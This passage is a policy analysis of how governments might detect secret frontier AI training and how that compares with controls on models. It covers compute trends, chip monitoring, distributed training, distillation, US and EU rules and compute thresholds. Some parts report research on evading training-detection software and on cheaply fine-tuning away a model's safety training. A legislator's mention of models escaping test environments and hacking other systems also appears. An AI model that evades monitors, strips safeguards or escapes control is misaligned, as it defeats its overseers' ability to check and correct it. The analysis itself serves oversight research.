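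### Falling compute requirements

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, by improving the data, model design or training method. Estimates of the rate vary widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a study of open models found about threefold.

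MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher rates. For each level of capability, its author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least training compute. Depending on how the author combined the lines, the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. These rates include post-training, which older estimates mostly leave out. They are also for matching a capability that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

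The lowest estimate comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and many new methods help little at that size but much more in large runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). The experiment may therefore understate progress at the frontier. For the same reason, a small secret project would gain less from new methods than a large one.

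Suppose that a project needs 100,000 H100s in December 2026 to train a model with a certain capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year and the training time stays the same, the project will need only 10,000 after:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis for the rate | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Small experiments | 44 months | August 2030 |
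| 3-fold | Long-run trend in pre-training | 25 months | January 2029 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 20 months | August 2028 |
| 20-fold | Recent models, expected rate | 9 months | September 2027 |
| 60-fold | Recent models, highest estimate | 7 months | July 2027 |

Public methods of finding data centres begin to fail at around 10,000 chips, so the project could become hard to detect within a year or stay visible until 2030. Its electricity use would fall faster than the number of H100s it needs. If the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, as Scher and Thiergart's source estimates, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the site's power draw would fall tenfold in about 18 months.

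The cost of using AI has fallen at a very different rate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches the score, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins, because companies can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly. The 13-fold rate is therefore weak evidence of how many chips a training run needs, but it suggests that a hidden cluster could do more work each year with a model of the same ability.

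Progress in pretraining also seems to have sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR, found that across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

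The loss figures do not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Better methods would make secret projects smaller, whereas larger runs would make them easier to find. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that both contributed. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then combined two years of research with a backlog of computing power. The jump would then be partly a one-off, and a poor guide to how quickly compute requirements will fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

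### A fixed capability and the moving frontier

A developer who wants to match the best models needs more compute each year. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year and take the same time, a project that needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in December 2026 would need 500,000 a year later and 2.5 million the year after. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer content with the December 2026 capability would need about 33,000 a year later and 11,000 the year after.

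AI companies have used better algorithms to build stronger models and have kept buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A state that wants to overtake its rivals will therefore probably remain detectable for some time, unless it already has the chips. A group that wants only one dangerous ability can wait until a model with that ability is cheaper to train. Epoch AI describes an extreme version of this worry, in which novices could afford to train models that help make biological weapons shortly after the leading companies first do. It adds that this depends on how fast the software improves.

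If a treaty stopped frontier development, a small developer would no longer fall behind. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold for it to cover the same dangerous capabilities.

### Computing power the developer already owns

A company with a million H100-equivalents could start a 100,000-chip project by reassigning a tenth of its capacity. If the chips were already busy, the site's electricity use might hardly change. A government could do the same with a company's data centre. The government might have to move other customers, some of whom could notice, but it could also choose a site that mostly serves the state. In either case, the warning time might be no longer than the training run.

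Someone would have to monitor the work inside the data centre to find such a project. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this could work under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty:

- Inspectors have continuing access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras watch them.
- Instruments outside the chips measure power use and network traffic.
- Security features inside the chips report or limit what they do.
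- Inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, because switching chips off works whatever they were running. But the inspectors would need the authority to order the shutdown. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work.

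Software could do some of the monitoring. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, once a second during about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. However, this result holds only if the operator cannot falsify the readings, and the largest machines they tested had only eight chips.

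The readings do not reveal a model's weights or training data, which should make companies more willing to share the readings. They can still reveal that training is taking place, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can reduce the power drawn at any one time, but training then takes longer.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training runs in 20 general ways over five rounds, improving the software after each round. The final version caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, even when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. It did worse when whoever hid the run could study its previous version. It missed up to 94% of these runs at first, and after retraining it caught 43% to 87% of disguises of this kind that it had not been trained on. Inspectors would therefore have to keep the software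 secret and update it often.

False alarms would also be common at a large site. The software misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, if a data centre's 12,500 servers were only running models for users, the software would flag about 380 of them in any half minute. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms, but some harmless programs might trigger alarms continually.

Even a correct alarm may be weak evidence of a violation, because AI companies train models in their data centres every day. If the rules only require companies to declare large runs, inspectors would need to add up all the training they detected and compare it with what the company had declared. An unexplained alarm would be much stronger evidence under a treaty that banned most large training runs.

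Existing chips are a more serious problem between states than within one. A regulator that can order companies to install monitoring inside data centres has a practical way to deal with it. A rival government cannot collect the readings from outside, so without an agreement it would need informants or other intelligence about the work.

### Distributed training

Distributed training lets several smaller sites do the work of one large data centre. In a common form of training, each group of chips processes a different share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their changes and continue training from the same updated weights.

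This exchange is quick inside a data centre, where connections are very fast, but it can take much longer between sites. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would take almost 11 minutes to send over a connection of 25 gigabits a second. If the sites exchanged their weights after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

The sites can instead train separately for longer before combining their results. The copies of the model drift apart in the meantime, so the developer usually needs more compute to reach the same quality. If it needed 30% more, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, a project that required 100,000 chips at one site would require 130,000 across several, though the sites would be harder to detect.

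Companies and governments have lawful reasons to use distributed training despite this drawback. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), found that in building European frontier models, distributed training would help most with electricity and politics. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one very large one, developers can apply for grid connections for all the sites at the same time, and more countries can share the benefits. The electrical advantages would also help a secret developer.

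Distributed training still requires chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026. A secret project using 100,000 would have needed about four-fifths of them, and other users would almost certainly have noticed. By 2030, Europe could have around 3.2 million, so the same project would need only about 3%, which would be harder to notice. As lawful distributed training spreads, links between data centres may also become more common and so less useful as a warning.

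A developer could also divide a training run among thousands of very small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this possibility for Scher and colleagues' treaty, which requires registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty forbids linking unregistered clusters to train a model together, but it did not deal well enough with a developer who collected thousands of chips in small groups and, if inspectors found one group, denied that it was connected to the others.

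MIRI's researcher used published experiments to simulate distributed training runs much larger than anyone has tried. In response, MIRI added a memory limit, so that a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory must also register. Nvidia's H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so the limit would reduce the largest unregistered cluster from 16 H200s to 9. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites.

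MIRI gives three other reasons to think such a network would be exposed. Governments would already have found and registered most chips, leaving few to hide. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the project. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence leading to the rest.

The number of people is probably the strongest of these reasons. If a network had 20,000 sites and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found in a year, the chance of at least one being found that year would be about 86%. A shortage of chips is less certain, since public data may leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspections would mainly help after a tip, because the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

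These arguments are weaker against a state that uses a few medium-sized sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would involve far fewer places, and the state could staff them with people who already have security clearances. Each site would break the registration rule by itself, but someone would still have to find it. This is the more worrying form of distributed training today, if the state can obtain the chips.

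### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which takes more compute each time someone uses it but leaves the weights unchanged.

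Both methods can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

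Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more run-time compute in the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much of the faster rise came from reinforcement learning alone. One of the four measures it examined also showed no acceleration.

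More capable models can take less compute to train than less capable ones. Epoch AI (2025) reported that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it expected GPT-6 to reverse this. Inspectors who prioritised models only by training compute would have given GPT-4.5 more attention than GPT-5.

A secret developer who started with an existing model could get some improvement without any training, by running the model for longer, and more from a series of modest training runs. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough effort, Epoch AI finds that extra run-time compute often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. But some tasks are beyond a model however long it runs, and reinforcement learning can bring them within reach, largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer runs.

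This is a serious problem for rules that count the compute in a single training run, because every run in the series may fall below the threshold. It also makes software that looks for training less dependable, because much of reinforcement learning is inference, with the model running to produce attempts. In Rahman and Tajdari's closest test, their improved software caught 87% to 100% of unfamiliar training runs disguised as inference.

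The search for chips is less affected, because reinforcement learning and run-time compute use the same hardware as pre-training. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning is slower and harder to scale up than pre-training. The main danger is a developer with an existing model and a narrow goal, who may need only a small cluster.

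Developers face a similar difficulty when they set limits for themselves. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pause at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A limit on chips avoids this particular problem because it covers every stage of training.

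### Tighter limits and their costs

Governments could respond to all these changes by setting lower thresholds and registering smaller clusters. Some proposals already limit the speed of a cluster as well as the total compute in a training run. The table converts the limits listed by Koopmanschap and Barten into equivalent numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required from | Ban on clusters above |
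|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No separate limit listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

Limits on cluster size cover reinforcement learning and run-time compute without anyone having to decide which kind of work the chips are doing. But they would be costly. Colossus 2 is roughly a hundred times larger than the biggest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow, so its owner would have to break it up or shut most of it down. Many universities and small companies can afford 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000. Those that bought them would have to register, giving inspectors many more places to check.

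Separate rules for post-training would cover some smaller projects. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s running at half their peak speed could do in just under five months. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any change that made a model more capable, however little compute it used. This rule is broader, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing a violation.

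If dangerous models came to need much less compute, control of chip production could eventually weaken too. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, but a simpler and smaller one might then be enough. They still expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Consumer graphics cards are another difficulty, because registering them would mean keeping records on ordinary people's computers. Most proposals concentrate on specialised AI chips.

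Any fixed limit would also lose its effect over time. If algorithms improved threefold a year, 16 chips in January 2029 could do what 160 could in December 2026. If algorithms improved 20-fold a year, 16 chips could do so by September 2027. Governments could lower the limit again or try to slow the research that makes training more efficient. Restricting this research would interfere with much legitimate science and be hard to enforce, since some useful experiments need fewer than eight H100-equivalents.

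## How does early detection compare with controls on the model itself?

Controls on models work best when a government already knows the developer and can give it orders, while early detection of computing power is mainly useful for finding developers the government does not know about. The two approaches therefore miss different projects, and neither can do much about a small group that already has a copy of a model's weights.

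### What each control needs

The main model-level controls are capability tests, release licences, built-in safeguards, access limits and protection of the weights.

In a capability test, testers give the model tasks that would show a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. They need a working copy of the model, good tests, and enough time and skill to get the model's best performance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that good tests do not exist yet, because testers can learn a great deal about a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that a larger model may have a dangerous new ability that nobody detects.

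A release licence requires the developer to get approval before offering a model to others. The regulator needs the legal power to refuse and enough staff to decide quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a review requirement is effective only if CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, can keep up with every frontier release. A licence also does little to restrain a developer who never plans to release the model.

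Built-in safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that check its inputs and outputs. They work while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The retraining can be very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

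Access limits restrict who can use a model, so the developer has to know who its users are. Protecting a model's weights means guarding them against theft, through measures such as encryption, staff vetting and limits on outgoing data. These measures do not restrain the company that owns the weights.

### Two kinds of evidence

| | Early detection of compute | Controls on the model |
|---|---|---|
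| Timing | Up to two years before the model exists, or only a few months if the chips are already installed | Mostly once there is a model to test |
| What it reveals | The size and location of a site, sometimes its owner | What a particular model can do |
| Who must cooperate | Sellers, utilities and cloud providers, but nobody for satellite images | The developer |
| False alarms | Ordinary data centres and bitcoin mines | Harmless models that look dangerous in tests |
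| Main costs | Intelligence work, chip records and inspections | Skilled testers and delayed releases |
| Privacy | Exposes the purchases and power use of many lawful businesses | Exposes the trade secrets of a few AI companies |

A detected data centre is evidence of computing capacity, but outsiders may still not know what its owner is training. Testing a model gives much better evidence of danger, but only if someone submits the model. If developers submit half of all dangerous models, and tests recognise 95% of those, testing would catch 47.5% of dangerous models. Raising the tests' accuracy to 99% would add only two percentage points, whereas finding the other developers and making them submit their models could double the total.

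Testers can start before training ends if the developer gives them saved versions of the unfinished model. This would reduce detection's timing advantage, but the developer would again have to cooperate.

A false alarm about a data centre can also do more harm than one about a model. If testers wrongly judge a model dangerous, its developer loses sales while they check again, whereas a government that makes the same mistake about a foreign data centre may start a diplomatic crisis or worse. A country accused of building a dangerous model could settle some of these doubts by letting inspectors test it, but they would have to make sure that the country had not shown them a weaker one.

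### The June action against Anthropic

The United States tried a model-level control in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the review of frontier models before release. The order described the review as voluntary. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that a compulsory licence would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one. Lawfare, another legal publication, reported that an earlier draft had given the government access to models 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days. Some critics of the draft had worried that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

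Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

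This shows how quickly a government can act against a known company. Anthropic controlled the servers and obeyed, so the government did not have to find a building, send inspectors or cut off a shipment of chips. But the control did not fit the product. The directive concerned foreigners, yet American customers lost the models too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart quickly enough. The government could not have sent a letter to a developer it did not know about, and a secret developer might have ignored one anyway.

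Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, including the failure to hire experts who could do the work.

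The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Without published rules, a developer close to the frontier may not know whether it has to come forward.

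### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would give these controls a firmer legal basis. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests models | Main power over models |
|---|---|---|
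| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and a power to block release |

The FRONTIER Act would apply to some developers before they have a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the version introduced in July, which the bill's sponsor has since revised. That version defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has "initiated training" of one. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding.

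However, the July version would have required only larger developers to register, publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits. These were companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A new company with rich backers and no revenue would have had lighter duties, even if it was training a model above the compute threshold. Such a company resembles the kind of private covert developer that outsiders most need to find.

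The SAFE AI Act would go further in combining model controls with limits on compute. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also have evaluators test models before companies used them internally, so a company could not avoid testing by keeping a model off the market.

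The outline's three sponsors announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), where Jacobs cited models that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The government would get its emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If the 99,000-chip project in the earlier example broke ground on the day the bill became law, it would have been training for a month by then.

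The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines state laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. These laws should make known developers easier to supervise, but state regulators have no satellites or spies to look for unknown ones.

### Europe's duty to notify

The EU AI Act uses compute to decide which models need closer attention. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so an honest developer can often give notice before the run begins. The Commission can then ask for information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the EU market.

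The 99,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about a day and a half. Even a developer who had not foreseen this would have to notify the Commission about 16 days into the run, with more than four months of training left. If the company obeys the law, the notification could therefore give nearly as much warning as detecting the start of training from outside, and it would also identify the model.

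A company that hides a training run will not notify the European Commission about it. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it learns that they broke the rule. The EU AI Act mainly covers models that reach the EU market, and it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret government project might not have to notify anyone.

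The Commission could check the notices it receives against chip records and cloud bills. A company that had rented enough computing power for a run of 10^26 FLOP but reported no model could be asked to explain why. A Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023 and 2024) would have made such checks easier by putting frontier models, certain chips and cloud services under one review office.

### Four cases

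The cases in the table assume that nobody inside the project comes forward.

| Case | Early detection | Model-level controls | Likely time of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state builds a secret data centre | Good chance if the site is large and new | Almost none | During construction |
| A licensed company trains an undisclosed model on its own chips | Little help, because it buys nothing new | Good chance with inspectors or evaluators on site | During training, or at the next audit |
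| A thief runs stolen weights | Little help unless the thief runs many copies | Good security may stop or reveal the theft | During the theft, or when someone uses the model |
| A small group adapts an openly released model | Almost none | Only a decision made before release | Probably after harm occurs |

**A secret state data centre.** A government hiding a project from its rivals will not apply to them for a licence or send them the model for testing. Its own regulator may have no authority over the project, or may be helping with it. Foreign model-level controls help only indirectly, by making it harder for the state to steal or copy a better model. Missing chips, construction and informants are the best evidence, and in the 99,000-chip example they could give up to 19 months of warning. If the state took over an existing data centre, some of these signals would be lost, and model-level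 controls would not make up for them.

**A licensed company with an undisclosed model.** There is no purchase to detect, but a regulator knows where the company's offices and data centres are. Evaluators working there could ask what each large cluster is doing, and instruments inside the data centre could check the answer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have given independent verifiers access to the largest companies' records at any time.

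Yearly audits would be much weaker. A 148-day run that started the day after an audit would finish about seven months before the next one. Fines might not deter a company either. The July version allowed up to $1 million a day for each violation, so the fine for one violation lasting the whole run would be at most $148 million, about 5% of the price of the chips. The penalties under the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers were heavier, with fines of up to $10 million a day and criminal charges for wilful violations, but they would apply only after the Secretary knew of the model and had issued an order.

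Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train the model, so searching for training clusters will not catch them. Licences and access limits will not stop them from using it either, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals. Protection therefore has to prevent the theft or stop it while it is happening.

A developer's security staff may have little time to notice that model weights are being stolen. A one-terabyte file of weights takes about two hours to copy over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. If the developer capped all outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights at 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take nine days, which would give staff longer to notice it. A cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

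The July FRONTIER bill would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to their weights. An early report would tell the government what the thief's model could do, because testers could examine the original. Detecting compute might then help if the thief wanted to use the model at scale. A thousand copies, each on 16 H100s, would need 16,000 chips and draw about 26 MW with cooling, enough for satellites to find, but a single copy would be far harder to find.

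A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them, as Khawam emphasises. Small groups can then change the model with little computing power. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a modified model as a derivative of the original, rather than a separate regulated model, unless the modification used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 120 years to do that much computation.

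The original developer and its regulator therefore have their best chance to act before the model is published. Testers would need to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and judge what the model could do after more training, which is harder than checking how well it refuses requests today. In the United States, the law may also limit regulation. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they do.

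### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns from worked answers instead of having to discover them, so its developer needs less compute. Developers do this openly with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending many questions to a commercial model and keeping the replies.

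In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The whole process cost less than $600. In a small early comparison, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model, though it had much less knowledge and made more mistakes.

DeepSeek gave a stronger demonstration in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of these models, based on Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics exam. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning instead of these examples.

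The training itself was probably quite small. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, going through them once would take:

6 × 32 billion × 800,000 × 5,000 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed could do this in a little over a day. The compute required is also well below the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would begin to monitor training. But the student model had already been through pre-training, which took far more compute, so this step needed so little only because Alibaba had published the model.

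Counting the compute used to generate the training examples adds little to the student model's total. The EU counts compute spent on synthetic data, but R1 could have generated 4 billion tokens with roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training R1 took more than ten thousand times as much compute, and the student's developer benefits mainly from that training.

Distillation makes detecting compute less reliable, especially when the student starts from an open model. Access limits are a better defence if the teacher is available only through its developer's servers. The developer can check customers' identities and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Some flagged accounts will belong to honest businesses, which may also send millions of similar requests. The developer can also show users less of the model's reasoning, though this makes it harder for customers to check.

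This defence cannot undo copying that has already happened, and it does nothing if the teacher's weights are public. A state trying to overtake everyone else would gain less from distillation, because somebody has to build the better teacher first. It might catch up more cheaply but would still need a large data centre to move ahead.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the compute thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B with only about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker also argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which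 scale. The paper suggested thresholds that change over time and measures of risk that include more than compute.

The evidence on whether AI models gain abilities suddenly is mixed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring method, because a model may get more digits right with each increase in size but earn no marks until the whole answer is correct. Either way, a regulator who knew only the compute would have had trouble predicting when the model would become useful for arithmetic.

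Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose models for closer examination, and should not rely on it to decide what precautions a model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same view and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test.

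This is a good answer for a regulator who can test the models that pass the filter, but less so for an intelligence agency looking at a foreign data centre, because the agency may never be able to test the models there. For the agency, Hooker's criticism is a reason to ask questions about a large site and to be careful about assuming that a small one is safe. The size of a site is still useful evidence, since anyone trying to build the most capable general model needs a great deal of compute.

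### Rules on use and social defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should put less effort into controlling chips or models and concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think restricting powerful AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They also point out that the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it and why, which governments can't learn from counting chips or testing the model.

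*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that as more developers become able to build a given model, controls on development become less practical and block more useful work. It therefore recommends preparing society as well, for example by improving defences against the attacks that AI makes easier.

These arguments are strongest for stolen, distilled and openly released models, where the other controls work worst. Better software security helps against a hacker whichever model they use, and screening orders for synthetic DNA makes some biological attacks harder even if nobody finds the attacker's computer. Rules on use let police and courts act against people who cause harm with models that nobody can withdraw.

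Controls on the model itself are weaker against a state that uses a secret model for its own purposes, since the state can ignore foreign rules on use. If the danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, punishing misuse afterwards may not help at all. Defences also take time to build, and early detection might give a government some of that time.

### Surveillance of lawful computing

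Early detection means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI would probably be ineffective and would concentrate power in the organisations allowed to use the best models. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, also list the concentration of power among the risks of their approach, along with threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets.

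Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from controls. They would use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, and would periodically review which hardware needs control. They also recommend legal safeguards against misuse and technical methods that protect privacy.

How well these limits protect people depends on how small a project the government wants to catch. A search for 100,000-chip clusters mostly concerns a few large companies and governments. Sastry and colleagues suggest leaving small users alone, which would be hard under a rule that covered 16 chips.
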